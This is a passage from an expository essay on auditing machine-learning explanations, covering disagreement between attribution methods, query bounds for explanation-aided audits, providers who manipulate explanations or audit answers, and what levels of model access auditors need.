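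Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

$$\frac{|\,\text{top}_k(A)\cap \text{top}_k(B)\,|}{k}$$

When the refused loan applicant is compared with the average applicant, income and debt have the two largest attributions, but when the comparison is with the approved applicant, savings and debt do. Only debt is in both pairs, so feature agreement for *k* = 2 is 0.5, even though the method and the model are the same.

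They then compared six attribution methods on four datasets of criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that predicted defendants' COMPAS risk levels, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally worse for the loan data, which had 20 features instead of 7, and severe for the news articles. For photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked image regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, while two methods that score individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

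Random error is unlikely to explain much of this disagreement. For methods that rely on sampling, Krishna and colleagues either increased the number of samples until the results stabilized or used far more samples than usual. For the defendants, they computed SHAP values exactly. They suggest that complex models are harder to explain accurately, so different methods go wrong in different ways.

One of their results fits better with the idea that the methods answer different questions. Four of the six methods use gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each feature. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. Gradient × Input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference point to the input. But the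 plain gradient disagreed strongly with both Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients.

The loan model shows how this can happen without any error. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad give the effect of one more unit of each feature. Both return the weights, 2, 3 and −4, and rank debt first for every applicant. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference give how much of the score each feature supplies. For the refused applicant, both return 10, 1.2 and −4 and rank income first.

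Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 researchers and practitioners how they dealt with conflicting explanations. Fourteen had met the problem in their own work. Of these, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method, five had no way of resolving it, and two suggested using another measure, such as fidelity to the model. When shown conflicting explanations, participants often chose one because its theory seemed better, its paper was newer, or it matched their intuition. The sample is tiny and the study is nearly five years old, but it gives little reason to expect professional judgement to fill the gap, since the participants were not applying a shared standard.

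Later work has partly separated errors from differences in meaning. *GRANITE* (2026) builds on research that traced disagreement between methods mainly to how they divide credit when features act together and how they treat correlated features. Both are choices about what to measure. GRANITE splits the data into regions where these choices make little difference, so the methods agree within each region. An auditor could use such a result to find cases where the choice of meaning hardly matters.

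*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model so that explanation methods agree about it. This could spare users some confusion, but *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) warns that explanations that agree can still all be wrong.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports experiments on 24 datasets in which models with identical predictive behaviour could receive substantially different attributions. Attributions tended to agree between models of the same type, but not between models of different types, such as a linear model and one built from decision trees. An auditor who relied on attributions could therefore reach different findings about two lenders that made the same decisions about the same people. Whether that is a fault depends, again, on whether the criterion concerns the decisions or the way the model reaches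 them.

Sarpong and Commey offer a practical way to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart. The auditor first checks that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features. The auditor then compares how each method represents a missing feature and what reference it uses, and measures each method's approximation error. The methods really disagree only if all of these match. Under this procedure, comparing the references is enough to resolve the conflict over the refused applicant's debt and savings.

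The sceptic is partly right, because some disagreement comes from poor approximations and better methods will reduce it. But the loan and immigration cases involve no approximation. Anyone can read both models in full and do the sums by hand, and the findings still conflict.

### Whether a causal model would settle the matter

In *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi (2026) argues that explainability has a ground truth, a correct explanation against which to check the others, and that it is the causal model of the system in question. Many researchers think there is no ground truth and blame their disputes on its absence. A causal model lists the variables, gives an equation for how each one depends on its causes, and specifies the probabilities of outside influences. The equation *X₁* = *Y* − *X₂* is part of such a model.

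Karimi sorts requests for explanation into six questions. Two are about what explains the data's distribution and what factors generate the data. Two are about how the model turns inputs into outputs and how its internal mechanisms work. The last two are about why the model made a particular decision and why the decision would have differed if the input had been different. Karimi then states two theorems. The first is that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six questions accurately and completely, under assumptions such as no unmeasured common causes. The second is that the true causal model is necessary, because anyone who has even one equation wrong will get at least one answer wrong.

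The theorems are less surprising than they sound. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model, so the result that the true causal model supplies such answers follows almost directly from the definition. The necessity theorem assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions, which is most of what it sets out to prove. Karimi replies that the point is to set a target. Statisticians also define a best possible classifier that they can almost never build, and find it useful to know what they are approximating.

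It does help as a target in the immigration case. An auditor who saw only the model might reasonably suspect discrimination from the weight of 1 on immigration status. The equation for the bureau score shows that the weight corrects an error elsewhere. It also explains how the answer in the last row of the table of readings can be "no" when the answer in the first is "yes".

The equation is hard to get. Karimi concedes that the true causal model is rarely available, and that even unlimited data may fit several causal models equally well. Suppose that years spent abroad lower the bureau score, and immigration status itself does not. If every recent immigrant in the data has spent years abroad and nobody else has, the four cases look the same as before. But changing someone's immigration status without changing where they have lived would now not affect the bureau score, and the decision would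 change. The last row of the table would become a "yes", and the auditor could not determine which version was true from any amount of this kind of data.

Even an auditor with the right causal model would not know what to report, because the model would give the correct result for every row of the table, and some results would still be "yes" and others "no". Karimi's scheme also depends on the question being asked. It starts by identifying that question, and how much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on the asker's purpose. The lender's auditor can use a causal model to work out what would happen to an applicant whose status changed. But the lender has to decide, when it writes the policy, whether to forbid that outcome or to forbid changing the decision when only the entry on the form changes.

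## How much an honest explanation helps an auditor

Suppose the lender's policy does not allow its model to be sensitive to the district an applicant lives in. If the lender explained each decision, an auditor might need fewer test applications to check this. Yadav and colleagues built the XAudit framework to work out how many fewer, assuming the explanations are honest.

### The auditor's task

In this framework, the provider keeps the model secret, but the auditor knows what type it is, such as a linear model or a decision tree. The provider and auditor agree on an explanation method in advance. The auditor sends an input, and the provider truthfully returns the model's decision and an explanation. After each reply, the auditor either sends another input or stops and reports whether the model has the property being audited. Each input is a query, and the query complexity of an audit is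 the number of queries the auditor makes before stopping.

A score *s* between 0 and 1 measures how far a model *h* has the property. For feature sensitivity, the score is the share of pairs that are responsive. Yadav and colleagues call a property testable if two models that make the same decision on every input always have the same score:

$$h_1(x)=h_2(x)\ \text{for all } x \;\Rightarrow\; s(h_1)=s(h_2)$$

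Feature sensitivity is testable because only two decisions determine whether a pair is responsive. An auditor can't tell from decisions alone whether the lender's staff can follow the model, which is one meaning of "explainable", because a short formula and a large neural network could make identical decisions. The auditor would have to look at the model or question the staff.

An (ε, δ)-auditor meets two conditions:

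$$s(h)>\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(\text{yes})\ge 1-\delta, \qquad s(h)=0 \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(\text{no})=1$$

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the auditor must be at least 95 per cent likely to catch a model if more than 1 per cent of pairs are responsive, and must never report sensitivity where there is none. The auditor is not guaranteed to catch a model that is sensitive on 1 per cent of pairs or fewer.

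### Query complexity in the worst case

The simplest method needs no explanations and works for any type of model. The auditor submits random pairs and reports sensitivity if any pair is responsive. If more than a share ε of pairs are responsive, the chance that *n* random pairs all miss is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the auditor needs

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\le\delta, \quad\text{that is, } n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1$$

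That makes 299 pairs, or 598 applications. In general, the number of pairs grows no faster than a constant multiple of (1/ε) log(1/δ).

For a linear model, one counterfactual is enough for an auditor to be certain whether the model uses debt, provided it is the closest in straight-line distance. The shortest path to a flat boundary is at right angles to it, which is the direction of the weights. The change in the refused loan applicant's closest counterfactual, (+0.19, +0.29, −0.39), is therefore parallel to the weights, (2, 3, −4). The model uses debt, because the entry for debt would be zero if it didn't.

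Comparing 299 pairs with one counterfactual overstates how much the counterfactual helps, because much of the saving comes from knowing that the model is linear, which random testing doesn't use. An auditor who uses that knowledge can learn the weights from decisions alone in O(*d* log(1/ε)) queries, where *d* is the number of features. If the loan model's cut-off counts as a fourth dimension, *d* log₂(1/ε) is about 27, though the actual number of queries depends on the constant factor.

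Anchors may not improve on this. Yadav and colleagues' auditor tracks all the weights that fit the replies so far and chooses each input to rule out as many of them as possible. An anchor describes a region where the decision stays the same, so the auditor can record points from that region without querying them. The auditor can stop once the error in the feature's weight *w* is at most ε/(2*C*). This is accurate enough because *s* ≤ *C*|*w*|, where *C* depends on the number of features, so a feature with a tiny weight can have only a few responsive pairs.

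In the worst case, the extra points add nothing. The anchor for the refusal in the loan example, "income at most 5, savings at most 0.4, debt at least 1", would be just as valid for a model that ignored debt and refused anyone with 2 × income + 3 × savings below 12. An honest provider could return this anchor, and the auditor would learn nothing about how the model uses debt. The bound with anchors is O(*d* log(2*C*/ε)), comparable to the bound without explanations.

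For decision trees, the explanation is the path of questions that led to the decision. If the audited feature appears on the path, the auditor reports that the tree is sensitive to it. Otherwise the auditor explores another branch by changing the input so that one of the questions has a different answer. In the worst case this takes O(*V*) queries for a tree with *V* nodes, because the auditor has to visit every branch.

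The method assumes that a feature in the tree affects some decision. But a tree can split on an applicant's sex and still produce the same decision for both sexes. The auditor would then wrongly report sensitivity to sex. A careful auditor would confirm the finding with a responsive pair.

| Evidence | Type of model | Queries in the worst case | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions on random pairs | Any | O((1/ε) log(1/δ)) | Responsive pairs may be rare |
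| Closest counterfactual | Linear | 1 | The change is parallel to the weights |
| Anchors | Linear | O(*d* log(2*C*/ε)) | A valid anchor may rule out no further weights |
| Decision paths | Decision tree | O(*V*) | The feature may be on the last branch |

Closest counterfactuals therefore help an auditor of a linear model, but in the worst case anchors do not.

### Typical cases

The worst case may be rare, so Yadav and colleagues also ran experiments on three public datasets: Adult (predicting whether someone earns over $50,000), Covertype (forest type) and Credit Default. For linear models, they compared worst-case anchors with "typical" ones, which were fixed-size boxes around each input. The auditor could take up to 30 extra points from each box. On Adult, typical anchors gave a lower error in the estimated weights than worst-case anchors did, with less than half the queries.

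That is a large reduction, but it may not hold for the anchors a provider would supply. The researchers drew the boxes themselves and kept only points with the same decision as the original input, so the anchors were never wrong. They also measured how quickly the auditor learned the weights and inferred from this that the audit would be faster.

For decision trees, they ran each audit 1,000 times. The feature of interest was sex for Adult and Credit Default, and the type of wilderness area for Covertype. These are the results for the shallowest and deepest trees:

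| Dataset and depth | Nodes | Nodes using the feature | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 9 | 188 | 3 | 11 | 248 |
| Adult, 15 | 1,158 | 31 | 10 | 160 |
| Covertype, 7 | 119 | 9 | 2 | 17 |
| Covertype, 15 | 4,196 | 57 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit Default, 9 | 234 | 3 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit Default, 15 | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |

Decision paths helped a great deal, but every tree in the experiment used the feature, so the auditor could stop as soon as a path included it. To be certain that a tree doesn't use the feature, the auditor would have to explore the whole tree. That could take about 2,100 queries for a tree with 4,196 nodes, while random testing needs 598 applications at the settings above. Decision paths therefore save queries when a lender breaks its policy, but auditing a lender that follows its policy could take far longer.

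### How exact the counterfactual must be

The one-query result requires every feature to be free to take any value. The lender that secretly subtracts a point for living in a certain district might record the district as 1 for residents and 0 for everyone else. For the refused applicant, who lives outside the district, the closest counterfactual would change that value from 0 to about −0.09. The applicant can't act on this, but an auditor can immediately see the penalty from it.

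A real lender would allow only 0 or 1 for the district. The closest counterfactual for this applicant then doesn't change the district. The same is true for an otherwise identical applicant inside the district, because changing that applicant's finances is a move of 0.71 units, while leaving the district and making up the rest is a move of 1.13 units. An auditor who applied the one-query rule to either explanation would wrongly clear the lender.

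The number of counterfactuals needed to reconstruct a linear model's whole decision rule also depends on how distance is measured. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) shows that one is enough with straight-line distance. With the sum of absolute changes, the paper's method takes *p* + 1 for a model with *p* features, because the closest counterfactual can then change only the feature with the largest weight. For example, the advice to pay off $7,000 of debt shows nothing about income or savings.

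An auditor interested in a single feature can do better by comparing two counterfactuals. The lender with the secret penalty refused two applicants whose applications differed only in the district, and told one to pay off $7,000 of debt and the other $9,500. In a linear model, the distance to the closest counterfactual is proportional to the gap between the score and the cut-off, so the different amounts prove that the district affects the score, even though both applicants were refused.

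Lenders may prefer robust counterfactuals, which still work if the applicant's figures change slightly. Otto and colleagues found that robust counterfactuals double the number of queries needed to reconstruct the rule, because the auditor must also ask for plain decisions. But with straight-line distance, the change that a robust counterfactual proposes is still parallel to the weights, so one is enough to test for feature sensitivity.

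### More complex models

Few lenders' models are as simple as those in XAudit, and later research suggests that its best result does not extend far beyond such models. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) used closest counterfactuals to reconstruct decision trees and random forests, which combine many trees. Each counterfactual reveals a nearby boundary, where the algorithm splits the space before querying each part again. In the worst case, the number of queries is O((*n*/*p*)ᵖ) for *n* thresholds on *p* features. With 30 thresholds spread over three features, (*n*/*p*)ᵖ is already 1,000.

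In experiments on datasets including Adult and COMPAS, the algorithm needed far fewer queries than an earlier method that used information about which leaf of the tree each input reached. The algorithm also had more help than XAudit's auditor, because it could request the closest counterfactual within any region it chose. An audit for one feature could stop early if that feature appeared in a counterfactual.

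Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) asked in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* whether an explanation gives its reader any information about a complex model beyond the decision itself. They compared the set of all models that fit the decision with the subset that also fits the explanation. The explanation is informative if, on a random sample of inputs, the subset cannot produce every pattern of outputs that the full set can.

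By this test, SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even when an honest provider computes them exactly. A deep enough tree can match any outputs on a finite sample and still have the required SHAP values, because it can confine the sampled inputs to tiny regions that barely affect those values. Trees of limited depth cannot do this, so SHAP values are informative for them.

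| Explanation | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of limited depth |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Uninformative | Informative |
| Anchor with exceptions | Uninformative | Informative |
| Anchor without exceptions | Informative | Informative |
| Some counterfactual, not necessarily the closest | Uninformative | Informative |
| Closest counterfactual | Informative | Informative |

The uninformative methods remain uninformative for any finite number of explanations, though the proof for anchors assumes that they do not overlap. This is less serious for auditors than it sounds, because Günther and colleagues ask only what someone can rule out with certainty and leave very probable conclusions to future work. Random testing cannot give certainty about a complex model either, but a conclusion with a 5 per cent chance of error is still useful to an auditor.

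Closest counterfactuals do well in the table, and an auditor could require a tool that finds them where one exists. Khouna and colleagues used OCEAN, which finds the closest counterfactual for tree-based models by solving an optimisation problem. Günther and colleagues are therefore too sweeping when they say that practical tools only search for a nearby input and do not guarantee that it is the closest. But an informative explanation may still not answer the auditor's question. The closest counterfactual shows that nobody nearer to the applicant gets a different decision, which may have no bearing on whether the model uses the district elsewhere.

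*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result about sensitivity, meaning whether small changes in a feature affect a model's output. For moderately complex models, including typical neural networks, someone who uses SHAP or Integrated Gradients to judge sensitivity cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing. Linear models are an exception. The paper recommends defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times, which is close to XAudit's random testing.

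SHAP can still help if the auditor applies it to the right inputs. Analysts often average the absolute SHAP values of a feature and discard the feature if the result is near zero. Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative attributions from cancelling out, but *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) showed that a feature can matter even when its SHAP value is zero for every input in the data.

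A small example shows how a sensitive feature can escape notice. Suppose a form records the applicant's district twice, as a check against fraud, and the model refuses anyone whose entries differ. There are two equally common districts, and the entries have matched for everyone so far. Take an output of 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The average output is 1. Revealing one entry lowers the expected output to 0.5, because SHAP fills in the other at random, and revealing the second raises it back to 1. Averaged over both orders, each entry's contribution is

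$$\tfrac12(0.5-1)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0$$

Every past applicant gets zero for both entries, yet changing either one turns an approval into a refusal.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing SHAP values, which creates combinations such as mismatched districts. They proved that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every possible combination of the values in the data, the model's output doesn't depend on that feature for any of them. They also proved that a small average on shuffled data means the feature has little effect on predictions, even with KernelSHAP, the usual approximation. A small average is therefore useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a feature has much influence overall. It can't show that a model complies with a policy forbidding any use of the district, because a penalty that affects very few people could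 leave the average close to zero.

### Other properties and trade secrets

XAudit covers only feature sensitivity, and explanations may be more or less useful for other properties. Yadav and colleagues cite concurrent work in which audits for demographic parity were more sensitive when they used Shapley values than when they used decisions alone. For a linear model, the closest counterfactual reveals the whole decision rule, so the auditor can calculate the approval rates of men and women without further queries, but still needs data on the real applicants.

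In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho compared what auditors gain from different resources. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, with varying gaps between two groups' average predictions. They then trained neural networks as auditors to estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries. More queries and a larger auditing network improved the estimates more than access to the classifier's inner layers did. For detecting whether a provider had manipulated its replies, access mattered more. The study tested access to a model's internals, not explanations, and the classifiers in the fairness test had only five inputs, so it is indirect evidence about lenders. But it supports the view that what an auditor needs depends on the property being audited.

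A very informative explanation also exposes more of the provider's model. The counterfactual that settles an audit of a linear model in one query reveals the lender's formula, apart from its scale, to anyone who receives it. Yadav and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a claim without revealing the information behind it, but leave combining them with XAudit to future work. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) instead estimates fairness across several groups with a limited number of queries, without trying to reconstruct the model. It proves that recovering the model from those queries is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. A formula as simple as the lender's might still be easy to recover.

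## Whether an auditor can check an explanation from a provider it does not trust

The XAudit results assume that the provider answers truthfully, but a lender with something to hide may not. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, where everyone wants the most informative explanation, from adversarial ones, where the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. A bank explaining a refusal to a customer who suspects discrimination is in an adversarial setting, because the customer could use an informative explanation to contest the decision. External audits are usually adversarial to some degree, since a finding of nonconformity harms the provider's interests.

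Bordt and colleagues add that people come to trust a human expert's reasons by checking them over many exchanges, which gives the expert an incentive to be honest. A refused applicant usually gets one letter and has no way to check the reasons in it.

### What an open term lets the provider choose

If the criterion only requires a system to be "explainable", a provider may be able to hide a penalty without lying. Suppose 1 in 100 applicants lives in the district where the lender secretly subtracts a point from everyone's score. A resident with the refused applicant's finances scores 6.2. If the lender computes SHAP values by comparing the resident with all applicants, the district's attribution is −1 × (1 − 0.01) = −0.99, which exposes the penalty. If it compares the resident only with applicants from the same district, the attribution is −1 × (1 − 1) = 0. Both numbers are correct SHAP values,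 and the lender could defend the second comparison as fairer because it compares people with their neighbours. It could also send a true counterfactual about paying off debt that doesn't mention the district.

According to Bordt and colleagues, the provider controls the explanation method, its settings, the exact model and, for methods such as SHAP, the reference data. Their experiments on public datasets show how much freedom this gives a provider. On the German Credit dataset, which has 20 features, a common type of black-box model yielded more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person, so a lender could choose the least embarrassing one. On a diabetes dataset, two models gave the same prediction in 94 per cent of cases, but their SHAP values could differ even in those cases. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP values of a classifier with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to distinguish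 from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. Researchers have also shown repeatedly that a provider can deliberately steer explanations towards the answer it wants.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for achieving the law's transparency aims in adversarial settings. Their argument is strongest when the criterion lets the provider choose the explanation method, its settings and the reference data. If a policy specified SHAP, its settings and last year's applicants as the reference data, an auditor with access to the model could recompute the attributions and find that −0.99 was right and 0 was wrong. The lender could still choose among models that fit its data about equally well, and an auditor would struggle to argue that it had chosen the wrong one. Bordt and colleagues say a regulator unwilling to allow any such discretion would have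 to forbid black boxes.

### Comparing explanations with decisions

An auditor who cannot see the model may still catch a false explanation by comparing it with the decisions other people received. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how many cases this takes. In its framework, a regulator or a group of applicants pools a random sample of cases, each with its input, decision and explanation. Unlike XAudit's auditor, they cannot choose the inputs.

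A local explanation of model *f* for a person *x* consists of a region *Rₓ* around that person and a simple rule *gₓ* that should match the model's decisions there. For an anchor, the region contains everyone who meets the anchor's conditions, and the rule gives them all the same decision. LIME and gradient-based methods fit this definition less exactly, but one can treat them as giving a linear rule for a small ball around the person.

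The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

$$L(E,f,x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\bigl[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\;\big|\;x'\in R_x\bigr]$$

Here *E* is the explanation method and *μ* is the distribution of people the system decides about. Suppose the lender tells an applicant that it refuses people with an income of at most 5 and a debt of at least 1. If the pooled sample contains 200 such people and 30 of them got loans, the estimated local loss is 30/200 = 0.15.

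The auditor then chooses a threshold *γ*, above which a local loss is unacceptable. The explainability loss is the share of people whose explanations reach that threshold:

$$L_\gamma(E,f)=\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\bigl[L(E,f,x)\geq\gamma\bigr]$$

If *γ* is 0.1 and 3 per cent of applicants get explanations that are wrong at least 10 per cent of the time, the explainability loss is 0.03. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg chose this measure over the average local loss because a few terrible explanations and many mediocre ones can produce the same average.

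A provider could reduce every local loss to zero by making each region contain only one person, as in "we refuse anyone exactly like you". Such explanations would be true but useless, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg measure the size of the regions by locality, *λ*, the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region covers.

### How many cases the auditor needs

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe an auditor that splits the sample into two parts and uses the cases in one part to check the explanations in the other. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of cases that is enough for this auditor is

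$$\frac{1}{\lambda\,(\gamma\,\epsilon_1)^2}+\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}$$

where *ε₁* is the leeway around the threshold, as a fraction of *γ*, and *ε₂* is the error allowed in the final estimate.

Suppose that each region covers at least 1 per cent of applicants, and that *γ* and *ε₁* are both 0.1. The auditor must then distinguish a local loss of 9 per cent from one of 11 per cent. By this formula, that takes about 1/(0.1 × 0.1)² = 10,000 people in the region. Only one applicant in 100 may belong to it, so the first term is

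$$\frac{1}{0.01\times 0.1^2\times 0.1^2}=1{,}000{,}000$$

before constants and logarithms. A lender with 20,000 applicants a year would take 50 years to collect a million cases. A less exacting auditor, who only needed to distinguish 5 per cent from 15 per cent, would have an *ε₁* of 0.5, and the term would fall to 40,000.

There is also a lower bound. For any auditor, there is some model and explanation method for which the auditor has at least a one-in-three chance of an inaccurate estimate if the number of cases is no more than

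$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon}\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)^{1-c_1\epsilon}$$

where *ε* is the larger of *ε₁* and *ε₂*, and *c₀* and *c₁* are constants. When *ε* is small, the exponent is close to 1, so both bounds grow roughly as 1/*λ*. Halving the size of the regions roughly doubles the number of cases.

The lower bound describes the worst case and does not prove that the auditor in the example needs a million cases. It applies only when both tolerances are below 1/48 and the locality is below *ε₂*², which is less than 1 in 2,300. With tolerances of 0.01 and the constants in the proof, the bound shows that about 130 cases can be too few when the locality is one in a million, and about 74,000 can be too few when it is one in a billion.

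Upper bounds on the number of samples can also be far higher than needed in practice. The guarantee in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), a paper about computing explanations rather than auditing them, required about 10¹¹ samples for the Adult dataset, but about 1,000 were enough in the experiments.

Catching a false claim can be much easier than measuring the explainability loss. If the lender says its rule has no exceptions, a single exception refutes the claim. Suppose the rule covers 1 per cent of applicants and is wrong for one in ten of them. One applicant in 1,000 is then an exception, and about 3,000 pooled cases give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A single exception doesn't refute an ordinary anchor, which allows some exceptions.

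### When the regions are tiny

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use an artificial example to show how small an explanation's region can become when there are many features. The data lie on three concentric spheres with slightly different radii, and a random point is equally likely to be on any of them. The model gives one decision on the inner and outer spheres and the opposite decision on the middle one. An explanation for a point on the outer sphere consists of a ball and a linear rule. If the ball is large, the spheres curve too much within it for a flat boundary to separate them. In *d* dimensions, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the points in the region or the region covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the data.

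With 20 dimensions, an explanation with a local loss below one-sixth covers at most 3⁻¹⁹ of the data, which is less than one part in a billion. If the data included everyone on Earth, the explanation would cover at most about seven people. An auditor with a million cases would probably have nobody to compare with the person who received the explanation.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg believe that explanations of image classifiers are similarly local, but they infer this from published examples rather than measuring it. They accept that anchors can be auditable for tabular data with few features. Their claim that groups of users can "never" audit explanations is therefore too strong, and their own upper bound shows that a large enough group can do so when the regions are large.

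Later theory supports their main result. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate a model's average decision around each person, as an auditor of anchors must. The number of cases needed depends partly on the size of the largest group of people in which nobody is in another's region. This group is large when there are many small, separate regions. The task can be hard even for an auditor who knows the model completely, because the averages also depend on who is in the population. An auditor with the model therefore still needs data about real applicants.

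This kind of check doesn't work for SHAP, because it is unclear what region or local rule a set of SHAP values describes. A low explainability loss also isn't enough to make an explanation trustworthy. The lender with the secret penalty could give the anchor "income at most 5, savings at most 0.4, debt at least 1" to residents of the district who meet those conditions. Nobody who meets them can score above 7.2, so the local loss is zero, but the anchor doesn't mention the district.

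### What more access would change

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see a third-party auditor with more access to the model as the only way forward, but leave open what kind of access it would need. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, had already distinguished several kinds. At the time, as far as the public knew, outsiders auditing the most advanced proprietary systems could mostly just submit inputs and read outputs. Adding Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's pooled cases to their list gives five levels:

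| Access | What the auditor gets | How it could reveal the secret penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled cases | Past inputs, decisions and explanations | Finding similar applicants with different decisions |
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Submitting pairs that differ only in the district |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as scores | Seeing a 1-point difference within a pair |
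| White-box | The whole model | Reading the weight on the district |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and internal test results | Finding out who added the penalty, and why |

The penalty changes the decision only for people who would otherwise score at least 10 but less than 11. An auditor who sees only decisions may have to submit many pairs to find one whose decisions differ, whereas an auditor who sees scores can detect the penalty from any pair.

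Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can submit inputs should ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly. That is good advice for finding out whether the lender uses the district. But the GDPR requires an explanation of what the company "actually applied", so a false explanation can itself be a breach. To find this kind of breach, the auditor has to compare the explanation with the model's behaviour.

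Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough. An auditor cannot try enough inputs to understand a system completely, and developers who know the tests can change the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying fault. Black-box explanation methods may also fail to identify which inputs caused an output. White-box access lets auditors search for failures more efficiently and sometimes trace a fault to a particular part of the model.

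### Audits that resist manipulation

Direct testing can also fail, because a dishonest provider can give false answers to the auditor's queries. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta had monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then run the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators therefore saw fewer scams without Meta having to screen all its advertisements.

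A provider can hide a small violation of demographic parity by giving the auditor a few false answers. If the auditor tests with applications from 200 men and 200 women, each changed decision moves one group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so two false answers can hide a gap of one point.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding from the provider which cases the auditor will use. The auditor and provider first agree on a large set of candidate cases, and the provider commits to a decision on every one. The auditor then retrieves the decisions for a random subset using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that lets someone read entries in a database without its owner learning which ones. A provider with an unfair model must therefore falsify decisions throughout the candidate set to be confident of passing.

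The auditor also includes some check cases for which it already knows the deployed system's decision, for example from a public version of the service. If the provider falsifies *m* of *n* answers and each of *k* check cases has a probability *q* of looking ordinary to the provider, the chance of catching it is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{qm}{n}\right)^k$$

Hiding the test cases increases the share of answers that the provider must falsify. For a model trained on the COMPAS data, Godinot and colleagues calculated how many answers the provider would have to falsify to hide half of the disparity between racial groups. In an ordinary audit, the number was 39 of 1,389, and an auditor with 50 check cases would catch the provider 68 per cent of the time. With hidden test cases, it was 156 of 2,778, and the auditor would catch the provider 90 per cent of the time.

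The method is much weaker when one group is small. For a hate-speech dataset in which the smaller language group made up 8 per cent of the cases, the chance of detection with 50 check cases rose only from 1.5 to 2.8 per cent. The provider also knows the candidate set and could behave fairly on those cases alone. Godinot and colleagues tested demographic parity, not explanations, but in principle a lender could commit to its explanations in the same way, before learning which ones the auditor would read.

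Access to a model's internals can also help expose false answers. In one experiment by Goyal and colleagues, a simulated provider sometimes returned a classifier's response to a different input from the one the auditor had submitted. The auditor, itself a neural network, had to identify these false responses. On a scale where 0.5 was equivalent to guessing and 1 was perfect, it scored about 0.5 when it saw only yes-or-no decisions, however many queries or parameters it had. It averaged roughly 0.7 when it saw the classifier's raw score and all the hidden layers.

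That is well short of reliable detection, and the classifiers had only five inputs. The simulated provider also returned real internal values from the other input, but a more determined provider might forge values to match the query. Goyal and colleagues say detecting such forgeries would take a more sophisticated auditor and many samples. Still, their results suggest that a provider that refuses access can't always make up for it by allowing more queries.

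### Objections about secrecy and security

Providers object that deeper access could expose trade secrets and personal data, and that a leaked model could help people misuse it. Casper and colleagues report that Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input-output auditing. They call this claim unsubstantiated, but the worry about secrecy has some basis. A single counterfactual can reveal the formula of a lender that uses a linear model, and Goyal and colleagues cite researchers who extracted training data through ordinary query access.

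Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can examine a model thoroughly without taking a copy of it. They could test it through an interface while it stayed on the provider's servers, or work in a secure room at the provider's offices. Nuclear inspection is a precedent for on-site work, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. Financial auditors accept confidentiality clauses and rules on conflicts of interest. Employees may be more likely than auditors to leak secrets, since competitors regularly try to recruit them. Testing through an interface is the least settled part of this reply, because some combinations of permitted outputs could let an auditor reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for disputes over particular requests, much as the GDPR lets an authority or court decide what to disclose when a company claims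 a trade secret.

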